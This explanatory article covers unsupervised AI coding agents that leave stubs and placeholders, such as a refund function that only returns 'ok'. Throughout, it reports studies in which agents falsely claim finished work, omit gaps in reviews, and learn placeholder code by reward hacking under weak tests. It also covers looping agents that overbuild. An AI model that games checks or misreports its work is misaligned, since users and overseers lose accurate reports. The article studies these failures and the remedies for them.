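# Unfinished work by unsupervised AI coding agents, and the planning, review and testing used against it

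## What coding agents do and what unfinished work looks like

A coding agent is a large language model (a program that generates text and code in response to written instructions) working in a loop with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and see the results. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. Programmers ask agents to make small repairs, build whole features and sometimes write entire applications. The agent often does this work in an unsupervised run, in which no person checks its steps before its final report.

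Agents that work alone often deliver only part of a task. The program starts and looks right, but a function does nothing, a page shows invented figures or a button has no effect. Sometimes the agent still says in its final report that the whole task is done.

Researchers and engineers disagree about why agents leave work unfinished. Some blame training that rewards code that only looks finished. Others blame limits on how much text a model can consider at once, or instructions that didn't spell out the whole task. Some engineers hold that no builder judges its own work well, some trust only the results of running tests, and others expect the problem to fade as models improve. Depending on their view, they recommend restarting the agent repeatedly, planning in stages with hostile criticism, reviewing the work in separate sessions, using layers of tests, or waiting for the next model.

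### The agent loop

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a model that calls tools and iterates "until a goal is achieved or a stopping condition is met". An agent can meet its stopping condition without achieving the goal, which leaves the work unfinished.

The stopping condition belongs to the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and rules for stopping. The programmer Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, compares the model to a brain and this software to a body. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work through a task in Codex:

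1. **Request.** The user types a task. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder, and sends all of this text to the model.
2. **Plan.** The model may look around the project or write a plan first. Codex has a tool for keeping such a plan up to date, but the basic loop does not compare the finished work with it.
3. **File edits.** The model cannot change a file by itself. It outputs a request for a tool call, and the harness carries the call out.
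4. **Commands.** In the same way the model can have the harness start the program or run its tests.
5. **Results.** The harness appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. Steps 3 to 5 may repeat hundreds of times.
6. **Decision to stop.** At some point the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. The harness treats this as the end.
7. **Final report.** The user receives that same message.

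The model therefore stops by writing its final report. Once it writes something like "I added the refund feature", control returns to the user without any other part of the basic loop checking the code.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a login file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug. This report is based on a test result, but the agent's loop does not require one. If the model had skipped the second test run and made the same report, the run would have ended in the same way.

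Users of Anthropic's harness can set a maximum number of cycles and a maximum cost for a run, and the harness returns an error when the agent reaches either. These limits stop runs that go on too long, but they don't prevent the agent from finishing too early.

By default, the model decides when it has finished. According to Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*, an ordinary run stops when Claude "judges it has completed the task or needs additional context". Researchers who test agents often leave the decision to the model too. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from incomplete client requirements, gives the coding agent the instruction "You decide how much work is needed."

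An agent can stop too early by reporting that it has finished or by asking the user a question, since either one ends the loop. Lynch recalls that in February 2025 an early agent would often declare tasks finished when it had barely begun them. In a later case, Lynch gave an agent a long task before going to bed. Two minutes later it stopped to ask what it should name a branch (a separate line of changes in the project), and the work had not started by morning.

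Each query to the model contains the text of the session so far, including the instructions, the earlier messages, the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. The query and the model's reply must together fit into the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. When a long session approaches this limit, the harness usually summarises the earlier parts so that the same agent can continue, a process called compaction.

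### What "finished" means: the refund example

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add refunds. A member of staff should be able to pick an order, enter an amount and send the money back to the customer. After an hour the agent reports that the feature is ready. The page looks good, and behind it stands this function:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
    return "ok"
    # TODO: call payment provider
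```

The function never contacts the payment provider, the outside company that moves the money. It returns "ok" for any order and any amount, so the page displays a success message and the order history may even list the refund, but the customer receives nothing. Programmers call a function that exists but does not do its job a stub. The comment is a placeholder, text left where the working code should be.

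Whether software is finished depends on what it was supposed to do. A specification is a written statement of this. It becomes useful for checking the work when someone breaks it down into acceptance criteria, single conditions that must hold before it counts as done. One criterion for the shop might be that after a 20-euro refund, the provider's records show 20 euros going back to the customer. Another might be that a refund larger than the order total fails with an error message. Lists of criteria can get long. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, two agents agreed on 27 criteria for one stage of a game-making program, its level editor.

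Tests turn criteria into something a computer can check, and the kind of test matters a good deal here. A unit test exercises one function in isolation:

```python
assert refund(order, 20) == "ok"
```

The stub passes, and it also passes every regression test. These tests check that existing features still work, and the agent has broken nothing. An integration test checks that several parts work together, such as the refund function and a practice version of the provider's system. The stub fails this test because it never sends a request. An end-to-end test uses the running program as a user would, by opening the page, picking an order and pressing the button. Even this test can miss the stub if it checks only for the success message and not that the money was refunded.

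### Forms of unfinished work

The refund function contains an explicit TODO. *TODO* (Al Mujahid and Imran, 2026) gives real examples from public code. One is a function that a developer had labelled as the work of Google's Gemini model. It contained only an instruction to print "TODO implement me", followed by Python's command for doing nothing.

An agent may instead leave an error that announces the gap:

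```python
def export_invoices(month):
    raise NotImplementedError("PDF export")
```

This is the easiest form to notice in use, since the program stops with an error as soon as somebody asks for an invoice export. A constant return value is quieter:

```python
def is_refundable(order):
    return True
```

Every order now qualifies for a refund, including one from six years ago. With fake data the program has something plausible to display:

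```python
def recent_orders(customer):
    return [{"id": 1001, "total": 49.90},
            {"id": 1002, "total": 15.00}]
```

Each customer sees the same two orders. A demonstration with a single test customer would look perfect.

On the screen itself, the typical case is a control connected to nothing:

```html
<button>Refund customer</button>
```

A button can appear in the browser without any code to respond to a click. The engineer who ran Anthropic's game-making experiment found the same problem on a larger scale. A lone agent had built the program from a one-sentence request, and at first it looked like what the engineer expected. The game characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input, because the code linking them to the running game was broken. Nothing on the screen showed where the fault was. Anthropic's guide to loops recommends that after adding a button, the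 agent should open the page, click the button and confirm that the expected change happens before reporting the work as complete.

The last form involves no bad code at all. The shop wants to show prices in the customer's own currency, and prices appear in twelve places. The agent changes eight:

```python
# in eight places
show(format_price(total, currency))

# in the other four
show("$" + str(total))
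```

Each of the four old lines is valid and used to be correct. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a task called for the same feature in three programming kits from the software company Sentry, written for Go, Python and Ruby. The agent, Codex with the model GPT-5.6-sol, narrowed the task to Go and left the other two kits unchanged. Agents can also leave work unfinished without losing sight of the full scope. In another run, an agent planned changes to two connected projects early on, made 769 requests to its model and never changed one of the two. *WideSWE* also reports agents that stopped once the tests passed in one project, even though they had already identified work to do in another.

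### Visible and silent gaps

Some of these gaps turn up in a plain text search. A programmer can type one command to list every line in a project that contains a telltale word:

```
grep -rnE "TODO|FIXME|NotImplementedError" .
```

In the shop, this finds the refund function and the invoice export. It misses the constant, the invented orders, the dead button and the four old prices, because their text looks no different from finished code.

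*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a written rule for incomplete functions so that a language model can sort thousands of samples. The rule covers an empty body, an error whose message contains words such as "not implemented" or "placeholder", and a return statement beside a comment that puts the work off. A constant return value alone does not count, since it may be the intended behaviour. This exclusion is reasonable, because a shop that gives refunds on everything would want `is_refundable` to return `True` every time, and only the specification can show whether that is intended. But the rule also means that an agent can take `refund` out of the category by deleting one comment. Customers would still get no money, and the code would no longer show that the work is unfinished.

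Patel and colleagues gave a separate label, "silent fallback", to code that substitutes a default value where the original would have failed. In one of their examples, a function should have reported failure to the code that called it, but for certain errors the agent's version printed the error message and continued. Such code isn't necessarily unfinished, and sometimes a default is right. But as with fake data, the program keeps running on something other than the real result.

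Patel and colleagues' experiment also gives some idea of how long differences missed by tests can last. Agents first rewrote functions whose contents the researchers had removed, and the new versions had to pass the project's existing tests. An agent then attempted a second task that built on that code. The researchers examined 262 cases in which the second task failed on agent-written code but succeeded on the human original, and in which the two versions differed in more than style. The difference remained after the second task in 225 of them. A judging model traced the failed test back to it in 54. Because the researchers selected cases in which the second task failed, the figures don't measure how common such differences are, but they do show that the differences often remain after the code has passed the old tests and another agent has worked on it.

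### Stubs as a legitimate method

Stubs can still be good practice. Programmers often outline a system first, with every function in place but most of them empty, and fill them in later. This lets them check early that the parts fit together, and it lets one person build the refund page while another waits for access to the payment provider. If the shop's owner had asked for a refund page to look at, the stub would have been a sensible way to deliver it.

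Human programmers leave many TODOs in their code. *An Exploratory Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Potdar and Shihab, 2014) examined the comments in Eclipse, Chromium OS, the Apache HTTP Server and ArgoUML, all large open-source projects. Technical debt means shortcuts that make later work harder, and it is self-admitted when the programmer writes it down in the code. Depending on the project, between 2.4 and 31 percent of the files contained such admissions. More experienced developers wrote most of them, and their number did not correlate with time pressure, so leaving them seems to be an ordinary habit of competent programmers.

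Not every such comment marks missing work, which limits what a text search can prove. *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025) quotes a TODO from Apache Ant about methods that do not exist yet, but also one from ArgoUML about an existing method that has grown too complex. Al Mujahid and Imran found the same mixture in 81 developer comments that mentioned both an AI tool and a shortcoming: 33 were about design, 17 about incomplete code, and 17 about missing or inadequate tests.

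Admitted debt becomes a problem when people forget about it. In Potdar and Shihab's four projects, developers eventually removed between 26.3 and 63.5 percent of it, so a good part stayed. Removal does not always mean repair, either. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, found that 20 to 50 percent of these comments disappeared by accident, when somebody deleted all the code around them. Developers mentioned only 8 percent of removals in the notes saved with their changes. A human programmer may remember next week that refunds are still missing, but a new agent session has only what the files and its instructions contain.

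The fault therefore lies in the gap that nobody declared, or that everybody forgot. Marron and Barr (2026), in *A-JIT*, want to make the declaration part of the programming language. In Bosque, an experimental language, a programmer or an agent can write a "hole", `?_`, where code is missing. Their example is a function that converts a weather forecast to metric units. In outline it looks like this:

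```
function convert(forecast: Forecast): ForecastSI
    ensures forecast.precipitation == 0.0f
        ==> $return.precip == none;
{
    ?_
}
```

The `ensures` part states a condition that the eventual code must meet, here that a forecast of zero rain becomes "none" rather than zero millimetres. The writer can also attach a description and sample inputs with their correct results. Unlike a comment, the hole has a fixed meaning, so the system running the program can recognise it. In Marron and Barr's design, the system first looks for a stored example that matches the input. If it finds none, an agent either works out a result for that one input or writes the missing function, and the system can ask the user when the answer is uncertain.

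Marron and Barr present a design with worked examples but no measurements. A hole also helps only if the agent writes one, and the construct doesn't stop an agent from returning a plausible constant instead.

An agent can declare unfinished work in plain words, whatever the programming language. The *SWE-Clar* instructions require the agent to compare its work with the requirements before delivery and "honestly identify anything unfinished". If the shop's agent had reported that the refund page was ready but `refund` did not yet contact the payment provider, the code would still have been incomplete, but the owner would have known not to switch the page on.

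## How often agents leave work unfinished and report it as done

### "Lazy coding" in 2023 and 2024

Programmers complained about unfinished code from language models well before agents could work alone for hours. In late 2023 many users of GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, called it lazy. When they asked for a change to a long file, it often wrote a comment such as "implement method here" instead of the code.

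Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes an early attempt to measure how models leave work unfinished. Aider is a tool that lets a language model edit a project's files. Its benchmark has 89 tasks from nine popular open-source Python projects. In each task, the model must move a function out of its class, the larger unit of code that contains it, and make it stand alone in the same file. This is close to cutting and pasting, but the model has to reproduce a long piece of code, which GPT-4 Turbo tended to abbreviate.

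To detect omitted code, the benchmark converts the edited file into a syntax tree, whose nodes represent elements of the code such as function calls and comparisons. The file must still be valid Python, the moved function must have about as many nodes as the original, and the class it came from must have shrunk by about that number. Comments produce no nodes, so a function fails if a comment has replaced half its code. The check does not run the moved code, so it can't show that the code still works.

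The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20 percent of the tasks when it answered in Aider's usual format, quoting the old lines and then writing the new ones. When Aider switched to unified diffs, which mark deleted lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, the score rose to 61 percent and the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4.

The count of lazy comments measures laziness more directly than the score does. At a score of 20 percent, about 71 tasks failed, but at most 12 of them failed because of a lazy comment. Tasks also failed when the tool misapplied an edit and left invalid code.

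Users tried to get complete code by telling the model that they were blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 or had a traumatic fear of truncated code. Aider tested a prompt that combined these appeals, and it made the scores worse in both formats.

In January 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that it intended to be less lazy. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reported that the new model did worse than its predecessor with unified diffs. It did better than its predecessor in the older format, but still not as well as either model did with diffs. That April another version scored 34 percent, and Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* called it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model by a significant margin.

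Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show how often agents omit code today. But the amount of omitted code depended on the set-up as well as the model, since the same model left a third as many lazy comments when it answered in a different format.

### What developers object to in real sessions

A later study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,574 agent sessions from 1,639 real projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The developers had either published their session logs with their code or agreed to let a tool record their sessions. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It found 29,896, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged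 93 percent genuine.

In 22.58 percent of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by announcing success or completion too early. In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and that the whole chain of functions worked. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

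The 22.58 percent is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected to something, not of all sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes across the 20,574 sessions, and a single session can contain several. Developers objected more often when agents violated an explicit constraint (38.33 percent) or misread what the developer wanted (26.95 percent). The groups overlap, and in over a quarter of the misreporting episodes the agent had also violated a constraint, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when something the developer had asked for was visibly missing.

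Tang and colleagues also classified the episodes by cause. Across all kinds of episodes, the most common cause was failure to follow a clear instruction, at 36.49 percent. Unclear instructions accounted for 15.36 percent, acting before gathering enough information for 11.11 percent, and losing track of the earlier conversation for 4.30 percent. They could not determine the cause from the log in 26.85 percent of all episodes and 48.17 percent of misreporting episodes.

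These numbers can't establish why agents leave work unfinished. "Failed to follow a clear instruction" largely describes what happened rather than why. The labels are also the least reliable part of the study. Two human annotators gave the same cause for only 65 percent of a sample, and the labelling model matched their agreed answer in 72 percent.

Most episodes wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust without damaging the project. The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.33 percent of episodes. In 91.49 percent of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 percent. This suggests that agents rarely fix such problems unprompted, though the study's design makes self-correction look rarer than it is. An episode entered the data only if a developer objected, so the study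 would usually miss cases where an agent noticed its mistake before anyone complained. The figures cover every kind of episode, not just misreporting.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share that involved misreporting rose. This may be because agents improved faster at other things, as the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell. The rise may also be partly due to command-line sessions becoming more common late in the period. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks in command-line tools, and misreporting made up 26.66 percent of episodes there, compared with 20.36 percent in code editors. When the researchers analysed each setting separately, the share still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

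These data don't include stubs that developers fixed without mentioning them or never found. This omission matters most for unsupervised runs, because nobody is present to object.

### Checking reports against the record

Researchers can avoid this dependence on complaints by comparing agents' reports with the logs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used. They took at most one report from each session, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and a second verified the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. The absence of a test was not enough on its own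 to make a claim unfaithful.

By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24 percent, contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 two and 57 three or more. The true share in the sample may be higher, because reports stayed in the total even when the records were insufficient to judge some of their claims. Yang and colleagues do not present the 37.24 percent as an estimate for all sessions. It mostly describes Anthropic's Claude models, which, according to Tang and colleagues, produced 94.9 percent of the agent responses they annotated in SWE-chat.

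An unfaithful claim need not concern unfinished work. To find out what such claims are about, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the error. They sorted 339 claims into four categories and eleven subtypes:

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Work called complete when a required part was missing (110); promised behaviour that fails under some condition (71); an intermediate result treated as proof that a feature works (56) |
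| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities (11), actions (13) or check results (21) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes (25); incorrect rules about how a tool or program behaves (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source (3), wrong object (13) or wrong version of the code (12) |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a claim can belong to several categories. They may also overstate some kinds of error, because users can only challenge false claims they notice, and a feature that does not work is easier to notice than a wrong explanation.

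In a case much like the four forgotten prices in the online shop, an agent had to provide a dropdown list for choosing a domain. It changed a form and the server code behind it, the program built without errors, and the agent reported "All changes are in place". But the separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used plain text fields.

In another case, the code was fine but the agent uploaded it to the wrong place. The user wanted two sets of changes combined in a particular pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project. The agent combined them, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". However, the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy. When the user pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts, the agent tried another branch name, still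 in the wrong place, before it found the right copy and delivered the work there.

Such repairs took an average of 4.29 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised these averages. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, while a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. The times include waiting for the agent and do not measure human labour. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 percent of their messages in these cases, against 17.90 percent in a random sample from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software itself rather than with the agent's false report. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector for unfaithful claims.

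### The same tasks given to twelve models

Developers give different agents different work, so session logs are a poor basis for comparing models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave the same five tasks to twelve models, 20 times each. In each task the agent had to review a set of files and report on them, such as checking a payments service before release or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fit into every model's context window. The agent was also prompted to describe how it had scoped its review.

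The researchers then checked in the tool records whether text from each file had reached the agent. A single line that occurred in no other file was enough for that file to count as opened. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of the runs. A judging model compared these incomplete runs with the agents' reports. In 80.4 percent of them the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The results by model, in numbers of runs, were:

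| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
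| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Each row covers 100 runs, except that Gemini refused three of the tasks and completed 40.

Models that did more of the work did not report it more honestly. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 opened every file in about the same share of runs, but when they had left files out, Opus's report said so in 25 of 61 runs and GPT-5.6-sol's in 3 of 59. Grok's reports rarely made an explicit false claim, but they usually didn't mention what had been left out, and a user who read only such a report would be no better informed than by a false one.

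An agent can sometimes do a good review without opening every file, so Smyth and colleagues also planted defects for the agents to find. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The experiment shows that false reports are common even when nobody has sabotaged the task or pressed the agent to lie. Its percentages are for reviewing files and may differ for coding tasks such as writing a refund feature.

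### Stubs, false claims and failed tasks

None of these studies counts stubs. The maintainability experiment by Patel and colleagues comes closest, because they had a model check 2,517 pieces of agent code against their rule for incomplete functions. But they report no rate of incomplete functions, either overall or for any of the four models they tested (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5).

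Such a rate would have been misleadingly low anyway, because the judging model reviewed only code that had passed the project's existing tests. An empty function usually fails the tests written for it, so those tests would already have filtered out most unfilled stubs. The remaining stubs would mainly have been in code that the tests didn't cover.

Benchmarks more often report failed tasks, and a program can fail a task without containing a stub. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), agents build whole programs from written specifications, and hidden tests decide whether they succeed. Of 121 submitted programs that failed, 95 passed at least 90 percent of their tests and 80 passed at least 95 percent. On one task, a program could pass 387 of 388 tests and still fail. This strict standard makes sense if the program lacks the rule that stops a shop from refunding more than a customer paid, but the resulting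 failure rate combines programs that pass nearly every test with programs that barely work.

The gap can be larger when a task spans several projects. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol fully solved at least one project in 83.33 percent of the tasks, but it often left another incomplete. The agents mostly preserved features that already worked, so regression tests would have revealed little of the unfinished work.

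An agent can also leave work unfinished without claiming to be done. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave agents 104 tasks, each to build a complete project and then call a "finish" tool. GPT-5 never called the tool in 84.5 percent of the tasks. A Qwen3 model called it within the first 100 rounds in 49.0 percent and never called it in 46.2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 never called it that early and failed to call it in only 1.9 percent. Newer models have replaced all three, but the comparison distinguishes agents that claim to be done too soon from those that run out of time or steps, which a failure rate alone would not.

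The refund function shows how the three measures come apart. Suppose that a hidden test checks the payment provider's records and also tries a refund larger than the order:

| What the agent delivers | Stub by Patel and colleagues' rule? | False claim? | Failed task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` returns "ok" beside a TODO; the report says that refunds work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same code; the report says that the provider is not connected yet | Yes | No | Yes |
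| The same code without the comment; the report says that refunds work | No | Yes | Yes |
| `refund` pays the customer but accepts amounts that are too large; the report says only that a 20-euro refund worked in a test | No | No | Yes |

An agent can also do its work successfully and still report something false. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly created four new to-do files but reported 14 pending items when there were 10.

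For this reason, there is no single rate for unfinished work. Tang and colleagues' 22.58 percent is a share of complaints, Yang and colleagues' 37.24 percent is a share of reports, and Smyth and colleagues' 80.4 percent is a share of reviews that were already incomplete. The agents were also doing different work under different conditions, so an average of these figures would be meaningless.

*AgentSWE* (2026) describes tasks in which coding agents build or improve other agents. Its analysis of the final reports did not count a failed hidden test as proof of a false report, since an agent might accurately describe the tests it had run itself. Nine reports made claims that the record did not support, and all nine said the work was complete. In four, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and said all the agent's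 citations led to real sources, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. A further 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. The numbers are small, but in this experiment agents' admissions of unfinished work were much more reliable than their claims to have finished.

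## The view that training rewards code that only looks finished

One explanation for unfinished work is that training has taught agents to produce it. Companies train language models on coding tasks and score the attempts automatically, usually by running tests. If a stub passes those tests, it earns the same score as working code. A stub is also easier to write and less likely to crash, so training may make stubs more common. An agent that writes a stub returning "ok" and reports success would then be repeating what scored well in training, without intending to deceive.

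This would explain why agents leave gaps even when the instructions are clear and the task is short. It also fits the kind of gap they leave, since finished work often gets the same automatic score as code that only runs and passes the existing tests.

### How scores become habits

A language model first learns to predict text, including large amounts of public code. Reinforcement learning comes later and changes the model according to how well its own attempts score. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, describe a typical procedure for code:

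1. The model writes a group of separate solutions to the same problem, 32 in their case.
2. A program runs each solution on sample inputs. A solution scores 1 if all its outputs are correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software compares each score with the rest of the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that the text of above-average solutions becomes more likely and the text of below-average solutions less likely.

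The comparison in step 3 uses a short formula:

```
advantage = (score - group average) / group standard deviation
```

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in the group are spread. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero, up to a limit on the size of each update.

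A single training run may test 150,000 programs, far more than anyone could read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a teaching example of a scoring function in about 20 lines of code. The function runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass, or 0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds. The model's score therefore depends entirely on what the tests check.

### The refund function as a training task

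Suppose that the refund feature is one of the training tasks and that its tests are weak:

```python
assert refund(order, 20) == "ok"
assert order_page_loads()
```

The model writes ten solutions. Two are stubs that return "ok", and both pass. The other eight try to send a request to a test version of the payment provider's system, which is harder because a missing field or a wrong password causes an error. Five of them crash and three work, so half of the ten solutions pass. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

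| Solutions | Advantage with the weak tests | Advantage if a test also checks the provider's records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 stubs | +1.00 each | −0.65 each |
| 3 working refunds | +1.00 each | +1.53 each |
| 5 crashed attempts | −1.00 each | −0.65 each |
| Average of the 8 honest attempts | −0.25 | +0.16 |

With the weak tests, a stub always scores above average and an honest attempt usually scores below it, so training reinforces the stub and, on balance, makes the model less likely to contact the provider. The formula that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues use also averages over the length of each solution, so training reinforces each word of a short stub more strongly than each word of long, working refund code.

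The three working refunds gain as much as the stubs, so the model also gets better at writing them. If it learned to connect to the provider every time, all ten solutions would score 1 and the stub would lose its advantage, but the weak tests would never make the stub less likely. A test of the provider's records makes it less likely at once, as the last column shows. The problem is therefore the weak tests, and reinforcement learning with better ones could teach the model to write code that works.

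Partial credit can make a model more likely to write stubs even when the tests are good. Suppose the task is so hard that all eight honest attempts crash, while the two stubs run but fail the tests. If only a full pass counts, all ten score 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. If code that runs without errors earns 0.2 points, each stub has an advantage of +2 and each honest attempt −0.5. The formula divides by the spread of scores within the group, so 0.2 points has the same effect as a full point when no solution scores higher.

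Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen 3 4B, a small model, using programming problems in Lua. Two models trained with partial credit solved 13.33 and 15.62 percent of a set of held-back problems, while a model trained without it solved 24.76 percent. The gap was smaller on a second benchmark, where the two models solved 18.57 and 20.16 percent and the third solved 23.00 percent. During training, the points for code that merely ran rose faster than the points for correct answers. The models often called their answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed "0".

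This is the most direct evidence for the view, because the model began to write stubs after the researchers changed the reward. But it comes from two runs with a small model and short contest problems. The researchers also noticed the problem and dropped the partial credit, and a company might do the same.

Other published methods do reward code for running. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.4 points if it runs without an error, 0.6 if it also prints anything, and the rest only for passing tests. A program that only prints "ok" would earn 0.6 even if it failed every test. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a method for training models to write tests, avoids a similar mistake. It doesn't reward tests for how much code they run, because a model could earn that reward with tests that check only that a function returns something. The refund stub would pass such a test.

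### Huntley's claim and the Ralph Wiggum loop

The programmer Geoffrey Huntley made this argument popular among users of coding agents. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley (2025) writes that Claude has an "inherent bias to do minimal and placeholder implementations". He argues that this is because models pursue their reward, and "the reward function is compiling code". Compiling turns source code into a program that a computer can run, and a placeholder compiles as well as finished code does.

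Huntley's remedy is to run the agent again and again, on the assumption that later sessions can find and finish what earlier ones left out. In its simplest form the method is one line:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Huntley's method starts an agent with a written prompt, waits for it to stop and then starts a new one with the same prompt, indefinitely. He named the method after a character in *The Simpsons* and used it to build CURSED, a new programming language.

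Before the loop starts, the user discusses the requirements at length with an agent and has it write them up as specifications, one per file. Every new session reloads these files and a to-do list called `fix_plan.md`. Huntley admits that this repetition is wasteful but accepts it because agents do worse as their context windows fill up.

In each session, the agent should do only the task it considers most important on the list. It must first search the code in case the feature already exists. After making its change, it runs the tests for that part of the program, writes down why they matter for later sessions, updates the list and saves the work. Huntley allows users to relax the one-task rule while a project is going well, and the instruction in a later prompt for CURSED is to do ten items at a time.

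The prompt also contains an order in capital letters: "DO NOT IMPLEMENT PLACEHOLDER OR SIMPLE IMPLEMENTATIONS. WE WANT FULL IMPLEMENTATIONS." The order ends with a threat to yell at the agent. Huntley warns that agents may ignore it early in a project, so the method does not depend on it.

The main safeguard is a separate planning prompt. It tells an agent to compare the existing code with the specifications, using up to 500 helper agents, and to look for TODOs, minimal implementations and placeholders. The agent turns its findings into a prioritised to-do list, and the user then switches the loop back to the building prompt. In the online shop, a planning session might find that `refund` never contacts the payment provider and add this to the list for a later session to fix. Because the agent consults the specifications, it could also catch `is_refundable`, which a text search would miss.

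None of this requires Huntley to be right about rewards. Comparing the code with the specifications could reveal a stub whatever caused it.

Anthropic offers its own version, *Ralph Loop*, whose page listed 196,527 installs. When the agent tries to stop, Ralph Loop gives it the same prompt again, until the agent writes an agreed phrase such as "DONE" or reaches a set number of rounds. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) objects that this version misses the purpose of the method, which is to divide the work into small pieces with a separate context window for each. Ralph Loop also lets the agent end the loop by saying it has finished, so a false claim can still stop the work early.

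### Where the loop fails

Huntley acknowledges that an agent using the method may search the code, miss an existing feature and write it a second time. Users sometimes wake up to a program that no longer compiles, and must either go back to an earlier version or write new prompts to fix it. CURSED once had so many compilation errors that the error list filled Claude's context window, and Huntley had to ask Gemini for a repair plan. The to-do list also goes wrong, and Huntley has thrown it away several times and had an agent write a new one.

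The loop also repeats mistakes in the specifications. One file for CURSED defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways, and Huntley noticed only after a month. Dex had one loop write specifications for a productivity tool and another build the tool from them, without reading the specifications or the code. The tool was poor, and the specifications were far from what Dex wanted.

An agent can also do too much. Dex reports that Huntley calls this "overbaking" and that a loop left running too long may add features such as post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers. In another of Dex's experiments, a loop spent six hours reorganising a website's code and reported that it had finished. Colleagues mostly liked the result, but the new code soon conflicted with other people's changes and they never merged it. Dex now prefers to run such a loop once a night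 and merge one small change at a time.

Huntley recommends the loop only for new projects, expects it to get them about 90 percent done, and says an experienced engineer needs to guide it.

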